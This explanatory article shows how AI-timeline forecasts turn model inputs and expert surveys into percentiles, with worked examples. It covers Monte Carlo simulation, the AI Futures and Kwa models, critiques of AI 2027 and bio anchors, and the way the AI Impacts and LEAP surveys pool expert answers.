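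Adding the p90s of two independent stages gives a p90 for the whole path that is too late, because the stages are unlikely both to be very slow. Since adding the p10s gives a date that is too early, a range made by adding percentiles is too wide. Medians don't add up either, because each stage can run over its median by much more than it can come in under it.

The lengths of the stages of AI development are probably correlated, but not perfectly. If AI learns to code early because training methods have improved in general, it may also learn to do research quickly. But if coding turns out to be easier than the rest of research, a short first stage could be followed by a long second one. The chance that both stages finish within their p10 times could then be below the 1% expected if they were independent.

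The safest method is to combine whole simulated futures instead of percentiles. The AI Futures Project's model does this by giving each simulated future a date for Automated Coder and a gap between that date and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In August, Halstead disagreed with the model's forecast for Automated Coder and reweighted the simulated futures until their dates matched Halstead's own forecast. Each future kept its original date and gap, which preserved any link between an early Automated Coder date and a short gap.

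Halstead also changed the gaps between milestones. The model leaves out AI's ability to speed up hardware design and production, which would make very long gaps unlikely. Halstead therefore capped the gap at ten, five or two years, or left it uncapped, each with equal probability. The model may also omit research steps that people can't speed up, so Halstead gave each simulated future a 25% chance of a minimum gap of six months. This made it less likely that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would follow Automated Coder almost immediately.

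## How does a simulation produce percentiles?

The simulated futures that Halstead reweighted came from a Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, the forecaster writes a formula that calculates an arrival date from inputs such as the current pace of progress. Each uncertain input gets a range instead of a single value. A computer then runs the formula many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and sorts the resulting dates. With 10,000 runs, the 1,000th earliest date is the p10, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,000th is the p90.

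### Nine runs by hand

With their August 2026 forecasts, Lifland and colleagues published a model of Automated Coder simple enough to run by hand. It uses the coding speedup, which is how many times faster engineers at leading AI companies work with AI than without it. If AI were useless, the speedup would be 1x, so AI's contribution is the speedup minus 1. The model assumes that this contribution doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level corresponding to Automated Coder.

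Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speedup of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20x at Automated Coder. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

doublings needed = log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25

time needed = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

All three inputs involve judgement. For the doubling time, Kokotajlo started with surveys in which the speedup reported by Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, which is the speedup minus 1, grew 12-fold from 0.25 to 3, or one doubling about every two months. He and his colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest AI in the comparison was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought the growth was slower. The current speedup is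 just as debatable. The same calculation gives 33 months if the current speedup is 1.2x and 13 months if it is 4x.

Suppose a forecaster accepts the current speedup of 2x but is unsure about the other two inputs. The doubling time could be 3, 5 or 8 months, and Automated Coder could need a speedup of 10x, 20x or 60x. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the waits in months are:

| Doubling time | AC at 10x | AC at 20x | AC at 60x |
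|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.5 | 12.7 | 17.6 |
| 5 months | 15.8 | 21.2 | 29.4 |
| 8 months | 25.4 | 34.0 | 47.1 |

In order, the nine dates are June, September and December 2027, February, May and September 2028, January and June 2029, and July 2030. Each has a probability of one in nine, or about 11%. The p10 is June 2027, because the first date alone brings the cumulative probability above 10%. The median is May 2028, because the fifth date raises the cumulative probability from 44% to 56%. The p90 is July 2030, the ninth date, because the first eight add up to only 89%.

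With so few runs, the p10 and p90 are the fastest and slowest runs. The forecast also gives no chance of arrival after July 2030, although nobody who chose these inputs would be certain of arrival by then.

### Why the run with median inputs is not the median

In the nine-run example, the median equals the result of the run that uses the middle value of each input. The two no longer match if the forecaster adds a 40% chance that the doubling time doubles after a year, perhaps because companies can't get enough chips.

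In a run with this slowdown, the part of the wait beyond 12 months takes twice as long. The 21.2-month run, for example, becomes 12 + 2 × 9.2, or about 30.5 months. Each of the nine original runs now has a 60% chance of staying the same and a 40% chance of slowing down. Near the middle of the sorted list, the probabilities add up as follows.

| Wait | Chance that AC has arrived |
|---|---|
| 19.7 months | 40.0% |
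| 21.2 months | 46.7% |
| 23.3 months | 51.1% |
| 25.4 months | 57.8% |

The median is now about 23 months, or July 2028. But the run with central values still takes 21 months, because it leaves out a slowdown that is less likely than not. That run's date is now only about the p47. The p90 is still 47 months, although the slowest run now takes 82.

Forecasters often publish a result "with median parameters", meaning a single run with every input at its median. This is easy to confuse with the median of all the runs. The two can differ more as a model includes more possible setbacks. With two independent setbacks that each have a 40% chance, the run with median inputs includes neither, but about 64% of all runs include at least one.

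An either-or input may have no sensible middle value. In the model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, METR's time horizon could grow in two main ways: exponentially, with each doubling taking the same amount of progress, or superexponentially, with each doubling taking less than the one before. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one version of the earlier model, with its other inputs at their medians, gave September 2028 for exponential growth and January 2027 for superexponential growth as the date of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than Automated Coder. A distribution can include both cases, though no single run falls naturally between them.

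Figures for the same model can differ for this reason. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which covers a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, reports a median AGI date of 2045 from a Monte Carlo analysis. The AI Futures Project gives 2040 for the same model with the parameter settings Davidson chose. Differences between versions of the model may explain part of the gap, but a reader who saw only the two dates might think Davidson had changed his mind.

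### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Listing every combination of input values soon becomes impractical as inputs are added. With three possible values for each input, a model with eight inputs has 6,561 combinations, and one with 33 has about 5.6 quadrillion. A Monte Carlo simulation instead samples combinations at random, and it can also draw values from continuous ranges.

In February 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa built an eight-parameter model of this kind, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The model forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development. It simulates a feedback loop in which better AI automates more research, which then produces better AI faster.

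The first equation gives f, the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated:

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E])

C is the computing power available, and S is software efficiency, which measures how much AI developers get out of that computing power. The product of C and S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so f approaches 100% without reaching it.

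The second equation gives the rate at which software efficiency improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the amount of human labour. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI has automated 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much it helps to add labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

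Kwa chose the following values, calling them "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and from asking around.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further improvement (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
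| Labour's share of those returns | 12% to 35% |
| Human labour (L) | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power (C) | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Each range has a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in a straight line to zero at the end of the range. The simulation draws each input independently, so a high value for one doesn't make a high value for another more likely.

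The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The slowness of automation and the difficulty of further improvement affect the date most. To go from 50% to 99% automation, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(4.6/v), where v is the speed of automation. That factor is about 1,000 at the fast end of Kwa's range and about 240 million at the slow end. Effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in January 2026. If that pace held, the 1,000-fold increase would take 2.7 years and the 240-million-fold increase would take 7.5. In the model, automation speeds up the growth of effective compute, while slower growth in computing power after 2029 reduces it.

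Kwa's graphs show 40 runs, which is enough to see the general pattern but too few to locate a p10 precisely. If the true chance of reaching the milestone by some date is 10%, four of the 40 runs will reach it by then on average, but two or six would not be surprising. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is about 0.3 percentage points. Extra runs make the model's percentiles more precise, but they can't correct a badly chosen input.

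Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on its exact dates. The model is hard to test against the past because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. Several of its assumptions are deliberately conservative. For example, it leaves out superexponential growth in time horizons and any separate improvement in AI's research judgement. It is less conservative in letting computing power substitute for labour somewhat more easily than the AI Futures Project's model does.

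### The AI Futures Model

Kwa wanted a simpler and more robust alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The AI Futures Project published that model in December 2025 and has since used updated versions for its forecasts. Both models have the same basic feedback loop, but the AI Futures Model separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

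The simulation starts with projections of computing power and human labour. Researchers and AI write code and use the computing power to run experiments, and research taste determines how much they learn from each one. What they learn raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute. Higher effective compute improves AI's coding ability and research taste, and the cycle repeats.

Each run passes through three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, which marks the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. Some runs then reach superintelligence within months, while in others progress slows until more computing power becomes available.

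To predict when Automated Coder will arrive, the model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute Automated Coder requires. The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon trend to the horizon that a forecaster thought Automated Coder would need. Lifland and colleagues have never been sure what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 they added two other methods, one based on the coding speedup and one on the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines their results accordingly.

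The time horizon method depends heavily on a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes an amount d of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale of effective compute, and each later doubling takes g times as much as the one before. The first n doublings then take

d × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

If g is 1, each doubling takes the same amount of progress, and the total for n doublings is n × d. For 15 doublings, the total is 15d if g is 1, 14d if g is 0.99, and 7.9d if g is 0.9. If g is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite amount of progress. With g at 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 10d of progress.

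Kwa found that changing this one parameter could move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The effect depends on the other inputs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo reported that replacing his superexponential trend with an exponential one would delay Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With both an exponential trend and the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, Automated Coder would arrive in 2030.

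We can't directly measure how hard future doublings will be. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland argued that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, so its time horizon should at some point become infinite. Lifland also thought that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones. To set the parameter, Lifland wrote down how hard various jumps seemed, without checking what value those answers implied, and then chose the value that fitted them best. Past data also had a small influence. In the April 2025 model, Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, exponential growth 45% and slower growth 10%. By August 2026, Lifland gave superexponential growth about 90%.

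### Where the tails come from

The early and late tails of a simulated forecast depend on the ranges of the inputs, how the inputs vary together, and which outcomes the formula allows.

In the nine-run example, suppose the forecaster changes the slowest doubling time from 8 months to 12. The median stays at 21 months, but the p90 moves from 47 months (July 2030) to 71 months (July 2032). Two forecasters who agree on the median could therefore differ by two years on the p90 because of a single guess about an unlikely value.

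The percentiles also depend on how probability is distributed within each range. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses log-uniform distributions, which give equal probability to equal ratios. If a doubling time could be anywhere from 2 to 32 months, a log-uniform distribution has a median of 8 months, because 8 is four times 2 and a quarter of 32. If every month in the range were equally likely, the median would be 17 months.

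Assuming that inputs are independent can make extreme dates look too unlikely. In the nine-run example, the slowest doubling time and the highest target occur together one time in nine. Suppose instead that they always go together, because if the last coding tasks are very hard for AI, progress towards them may also be slow. If the fastest doubling time also always goes with the lowest target, only three results remain:

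| How the inputs vary | Possible waits in months | Chance of a 47-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | Nine, from 9.5 to 47.1 | 11% |
| Slow growth with a high target | 9.5, 21.2 or 47.1 | 33% |
| Slow growth with a low target | 17.6, 21.2 or 25.4 | 0% |

The individual ranges are the same in all three cases, and so is the median. Only the tails differ.

Correlation between inputs also affects the late tail in Kwa's model. Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 would need both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty. Suppose "slow" means a value of 1/v above 3.6 and "steeply rising" means β above 0.9. If the triangular distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, the chances are about 10% and 4%, respectively. If the inputs are independent, the chance of both is 0.4%. If steeply rising difficulty always came with slow automation, that chance would be ten times as high, at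 4%.

The AI Futures Model deliberately links some inputs. For example, if AI's coding ability improves quickly in a run, its research taste tends to improve quickly too. One of the model's measures is how much faster each doubling of AI's contribution to research would come than the last if only research taste were improving. This acceleration was at least as strong as in the earlier *AI 2027* model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. A model with independent inputs could miss part of this connection between early arrival and rapid progress afterwards.

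The tails of a forecast can't include outcomes that the model rules out, however wide the input ranges are. In the three-parameter model, AI's contribution doubles forever, so Automated Coder always arrives. Kwa's model never reaches full automation, so it can't give a date for it. Kwa expects every sensible model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless AI progress stalls or is deliberately slowed. A reader who takes a stall or slowdown seriously would need to add its probability separately.

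The late tail also relies on extending trends far beyond the data. The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, trusting a trend for about as long as it has already lasted, and says it would not confidently extend METR's trend for 30 years. But its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond. Lifland's December 2025 version had a p90 of 2062, 37 years away, so that date depends on what the model projects for years in which its developers trust it much less.

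### When the starting point hardly matters

In 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. One of titotal's main objections was to its superexponential growth curve. With the model's central values, the time horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings was therefore

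4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. For example, suppose AI could initially do only tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a time horizon 60 billion times shorter. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, or 20,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. The waits to reach that horizon are as follows.

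| Starting time horizon | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

The unrealistically low starting point delays the milestone by more than 13 years under exponential growth, but by only eight months under superexponential growth.

These figures leave out the model's separate assumption that AI speeds up AI research, which shortens all the waits. A reader ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond starting point and found that the distribution still peaked in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. About 45% of the runs used the superexponential curve, so those runs largely determined the early tail and strongly influenced the median.

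titotal also objected that the 10% shortening was the same in every superexponential run, with no range of uncertainty and little evidence for that particular number. With METR's 11 data points, titotal fitted two curves almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The data could not show which was right, so the choice of curve determined much of the forecast.

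Lifland, replying for Kokotajlo as well, accepted several of titotal's corrections and paid a $500 reward for them. But Lifland still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility and thought the model was the least bad one available. In Lifland's view, a model limited to well-measured quantities would leave out important influences on AI progress, and publishing rough estimates at least lets other people criticise them. Lifland also argued that anyone who accepted the rest of the model should see more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, even if they were confident that growth was not inherently superexponential.

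Lifland conceded that the 15-nanosecond result was probably wrong. If AI had such a short time horizon, Lifland would have given strong superexponential growth a much lower probability. Lifland had chosen the growth curve with the actual starting point in mind, but the simulation treated the two as unrelated.

The nanosecond test shows that evidence about current AI abilities could barely change the model's forecast, since very different measurements led to similar early dates. It doesn't show that the forecast for the real starting point was wrong, because the test used an unrealistic input. The reply is convincing on the need for guesses, but it doesn't justify using a single value for a guess as influential as the 10% shortening. A later version of the model included uncertainty about the shortening. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25% to 40%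 chance of one arriving by the end of 2027.

### One misjudged input

A single input had an even larger effect on one of the best-known earlier forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Cotra based several estimates on biology, such as the computation done by a human brain or by all animal brains over the course of evolution, and gave each a weight. The report then forecast when AI developers would be able to afford that much effective compute, with a median of around 2050.

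Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, compares the report's inputs with later data. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

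The report's forecast required roughly a trillion-fold increase in effective compute. Reaching that level would take almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold growth. Cotra's actual calculation is much more complicated than this. The analyst John Crox did a fuller check by putting the newer growth figures into Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's and adds AI's contribution to AI research. This moved the date for AGI to 2030.

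Cotra had warned that this input had received the least research of the report's four main components. The estimate came mainly from a study of image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow, well-defined benchmark more easily than a general AI. The study's figure was already too low for the most advanced AI, and Cotra's adjustment lowered it further.

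The report used a wide range of training requirements but, as the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out, it used single values for algorithmic progress and for the rate at which computing prices fall. Uncertainty about those two inputs therefore could not widen the distribution. By 2026, a typical median forecast was so early that the report had given the milestone less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. Drawing algorithmic progress from a wide range would have made the early tail larger, even with the same central estimate.

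### From model output to a person's forecast

A simulation's percentiles describe what happens in the model. A forecaster who thinks the model leaves something out has to adjust them to get their own all-things-considered forecast.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs gave Automated Coder a median of late 2030 and a p90 of 2062. Lifland's own forecast was later, with a median of mid-2032 and a p90 of 2085, mainly because of undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, the same reasons as in August 2026. The model assumed that the supply of data would keep pace with better algorithms. Lifland thought a shortage was more likely to slow progress than an abundance was to speed it up, at least if AI-generated data proved a poor substitute.

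The allowance for undiscovered mistakes came partly from experience. In April 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 because of possible unknown problems. By December 2025, Lifland thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. The adjustment to the new model was smaller because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

Kokotajlo instead handled the same problem by keeping the model's median and making both tails larger. He gave a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. His intuition was that Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model instead.

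An unknown mistake can make a forecast too early or too late. Lifland's experience with the *AI 2027* model was a reason to move dates later, but Cotra's report had given dates that were too late, and by November 2026 AI progress had outpaced the AI Futures Model. Without a specific reason to expect delays, such as a shortage of data, Kokotajlo's approach of widening both tails seems better supported than moving the whole forecast later.

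Kwa's model needs a similar adjustment. Lifland thought it assigned an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that an all-things-considered forecast should be more uncertain.

A forecaster's judgement also affects the model before any adjustment, because the same person often chooses the inputs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo noticed that the methods based on time horizons, coding speedup and revenue gave him almost the same date for Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and took the agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have subconsciously chosen inputs that supported their existing views. Because one person guessed the inputs for all three methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used a separate set of measurements.

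Kokotajlo also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after the scenario's publication in April 2025. He estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed. At that speed, Automated Coder would take about 2.3 years (1.75 / 0.75) and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. This comparison led him to set his own median one month earlier than the full model's.

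The August post therefore implies three central dates for Kokotajlo. The three-parameter model gives May 2028 with his median inputs, and the full model's median is about December 2027. His actual forecast is his all-things-considered median, November 2027.

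## What does a percentile mean when many experts are asked?

When one person forecasts a milestone, the p50 comes from that person's own curve. A survey collects many curves, and the analyst has to choose how to turn them into one date. The phrase "the experts' 50% date" can refer to any of these:

- the median of the experts' medians, which is the middle date when the analyst puts every expert's p50 in order
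- the median of a pooled distribution, which is the date at which the experts' average probability reaches 50%
- the date by which half the experts expect the milestone, when each expert has named a single date

### Three experts and three answers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carol give the following chances that AI will reach a milestone.

| Chance of arrival within | Ana | Ben | Carol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
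| 2 years | 27% | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 4% | 3% | 19% |
| 5 years | 76% | 10% | 8% | 31% |
| 10 years | 96% | 32% | 22% | 50% |
| 15 years | 99% | 50% | 32% | 60% |
| 30 years | 100% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 60 years | 100% | 99% | 71% | 90% |

Ana's median is 3 years, Ben's is 15 and Carol's is 30, so the median of the medians is 15 years. The pooled median is the time at which the average of their probabilities reaches 50%, which is 10 years.

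Suppose a journalist asks all three when they expect the milestone, and each names the year they consider most likely. Ana says 3 years, Carol says 7 and Ben says 8, all of which fit the table. The journalist could truthfully write that most of the experts expect the milestone within 7 years. If the three had instead named the date by which arrival becomes more likely than not, the journalist would have reported 15 years, the same as the median of the medians.

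The choice of method affects the tails even more than the middle.

| Method | p10 | Median | p90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the three experts' percentiles | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| Pooled distribution | 2 years | 10 years | 60 years |

Pooling widens the tails because a single expert can account for almost all the probability in a tail. Ana contributes 27 of the 30 percentage points that bring the average to 10% after two years, and Carol contributes 29 of the 30 points that remain after 60 years.

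Taking medians hides this disagreement. Ben has the middle probability in every row, so the median method reproduces Ben's forecast. If Carol became certain that the milestone would never arrive, the median method would give the same results, but the pooled median would move from 10 years to just over 15. There would be no pooled p90, because the average probability could never exceed two thirds.

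A pooled curve is the right forecast for someone who thinks that one of the three experts is correct but has no idea which. It has a blind spot of its own, though, because it mixes disagreement between experts with the uncertainty of each one. Suppose one expert is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2060. Pooling their views gives a 50% chance of each year. Two experts who agree completely, and who each see a 50% chance of 2030 and a 50% chance of 2060, produce exactly the same pooled forecast. For equally weighted experts,

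pooled variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The spread comes entirely from the second term in the first pair and entirely from the first term in the second pair. A reader can tell the two cases apart only if the survey also publishes the range of individual answers.

Headlines sometimes use the earliest date anyone has given. For example, Live Science ran the headline *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* above a summary stating that scientists generally expect AGI before 2040. The earliest date in a collection is not a p10, because adding more forecasts can make it earlier but never later, even if nobody changes their mind.

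### How the 2023 survey reached 2047

The best-known pooled date in AI forecasting, 2047, comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered each a $50 reward. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part.

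The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to estimate when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone used them, and to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Half gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the machines would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

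Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the probabilities from all 1,714 curves at each date. The average probability reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

The 2047 date is therefore a pooled median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls it a "median estimate", which most readers would take to mean the middle researcher's date. The review also describes the milestone as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task.

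It is unclear whether even half the researchers thought the milestone more likely than not by 2047. The individual answers, which AI Impacts has published, differ between the half of the sample who gave dates and the half who gave probabilities. Among those who gave dates, the middle answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, or 2043, so more than half of them thought arrival by 2047 more likely than not. Among those who gave probabilities, the middle answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, so probably fewer than half of them thought arrival by 2047 more likely than not.

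In the real answers, a minority with much higher probabilities also made the early tail larger, as Ana did. Among people who gave probabilities, this minority pulled the average chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years up to 18%, while the middle answer was 10%.

Averaging the dates themselves would not have worked, because some respondents answered "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. The median answer for the 90% date was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000 years. One "never" in roughly 220 answers is enough to produce a mean that large.

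An analyst can avoid the problem by taking the median of the medians, as the AI Futures Project did in its own survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, 17 years earlier than 2047, but the surveys differ in more than method. The project's definition covers only cognitive tasks, and its participants answered later and were not a sample of published AI researchers.

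AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey of AI researchers, but its headline finding was about policy. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

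### Why the wording moved the date by decades

The 2023 survey asked a different group of 774 respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled median was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for every task.

| Pooled forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, all tasks | 2029 | 2027 |
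| 50% chance, all tasks | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance, all occupations | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, all occupations | 2164 | 2116 |

The date for occupations is later than the date for tasks, which is odd. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The survey assigned the questions at random, so a difference in who answered them is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

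Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, people asked about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

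The assumption about disruption can't easily explain the gap alone. The pooled chance of automation by 2051 was 20% for occupations and more than 50% for tasks. If fear of disruption accounted for the whole difference, researchers would on average have to assign at least a 60% chance to a disruption that prevented automation by then, because a 40% chance of avoiding one, multiplied by 50%, gives 20%.

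The forecasts also depended heavily on whether people were asked for dates or for probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the pooled median was 2040 (17 years from 2023) among people who gave dates and 2057 (34 years from 2023) among people who gave probabilities. Both groups considered the same milestone and the same assumption about science.

The pattern recurs across the survey. About 85% of the people who gave dates for the automation of retail sales jobs thought it had at least a 50% chance of happening by 2043. The median answer for 2043 was exactly 50% among people who gave probabilities.

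Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. They got 2047 this way, but would have gotten 2040 if they had asked the same population only for dates.

These effects weaken any claim about when researchers expect the milestone, but they weaken comparisons over time less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording and both forms of the question, so the 13-year shift between them probably reflects a real change of opinion. The 2023 survey invited researchers from four more venues, but where Grace and colleagues checked, respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the rest.

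Bias in who responded seems a smaller problem than wording. For example, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to take part, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the others, so their lower response rate would have made the pooled date slightly too late.

### Adamczewski's single curve

In 2024, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the survey for AI Impacts. He treated tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. For each date, he took the median of the respondents' probabilities, whereas Grace and colleagues had taken the mean.

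| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 comes from a split among the respondents. On the curves fitted to their answers, the chance of full automation by 2100 was close to zero for many people and close to 100% for many others. A sizeable minority remained doubtful even for the year 2500, which kept the average below 80% for centuries. The median doesn't depend on how extreme that minority is, so it reaches 80% much sooner.

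Adamczewski's combined curve is narrower than either original curve, although the experts behind it disagree just as much. He therefore also reports the range of their views. The middle half of experts gave chances from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103.

The original charts show a much narrower band around the pooled curve, which a casual reader could mistake for agreement among the researchers. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, which measures how much the average might have changed with a different sample of researchers. Four times as many respondents would make the band about half as wide, even if they disagreed just as much. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

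Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is a better method than the average. He chose it partly for convenience, because taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the median date at each probability. In the example above, both medians are Ben's.

He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. If two experts say 1% and 10%, their average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to about 1.0%. The larger drop makes sense if the first expert has good reason to be so sure, but not if that expert is overconfident. The method also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

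The gamma curves also distorted some respondents' forecasts, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can't always pass through three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

Adamczewski combined the two questions mainly because readers were noticing only one of them. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that quoted either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. A combined figure prevents this kind of selection, but someone who sees only 2073 will not learn that one wording produced 2047 and the other 2116. That gap may be the survey's most important finding about how firmly researchers hold these views. Quoting both dates seems better where there is room, and Adamczewski himself advises against reducing the survey to a single median year.

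### The condition in the LEAP forecast

A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. It includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from the AI industry, and "superforecasters", named for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives the results of the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

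The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same post instead describes a system that beats top human performance on most such tasks, which requires greater skill.

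Panellists then estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Panellists also forecast the year this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100, so someone who held exactly these views would put the overall chances lower.

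| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

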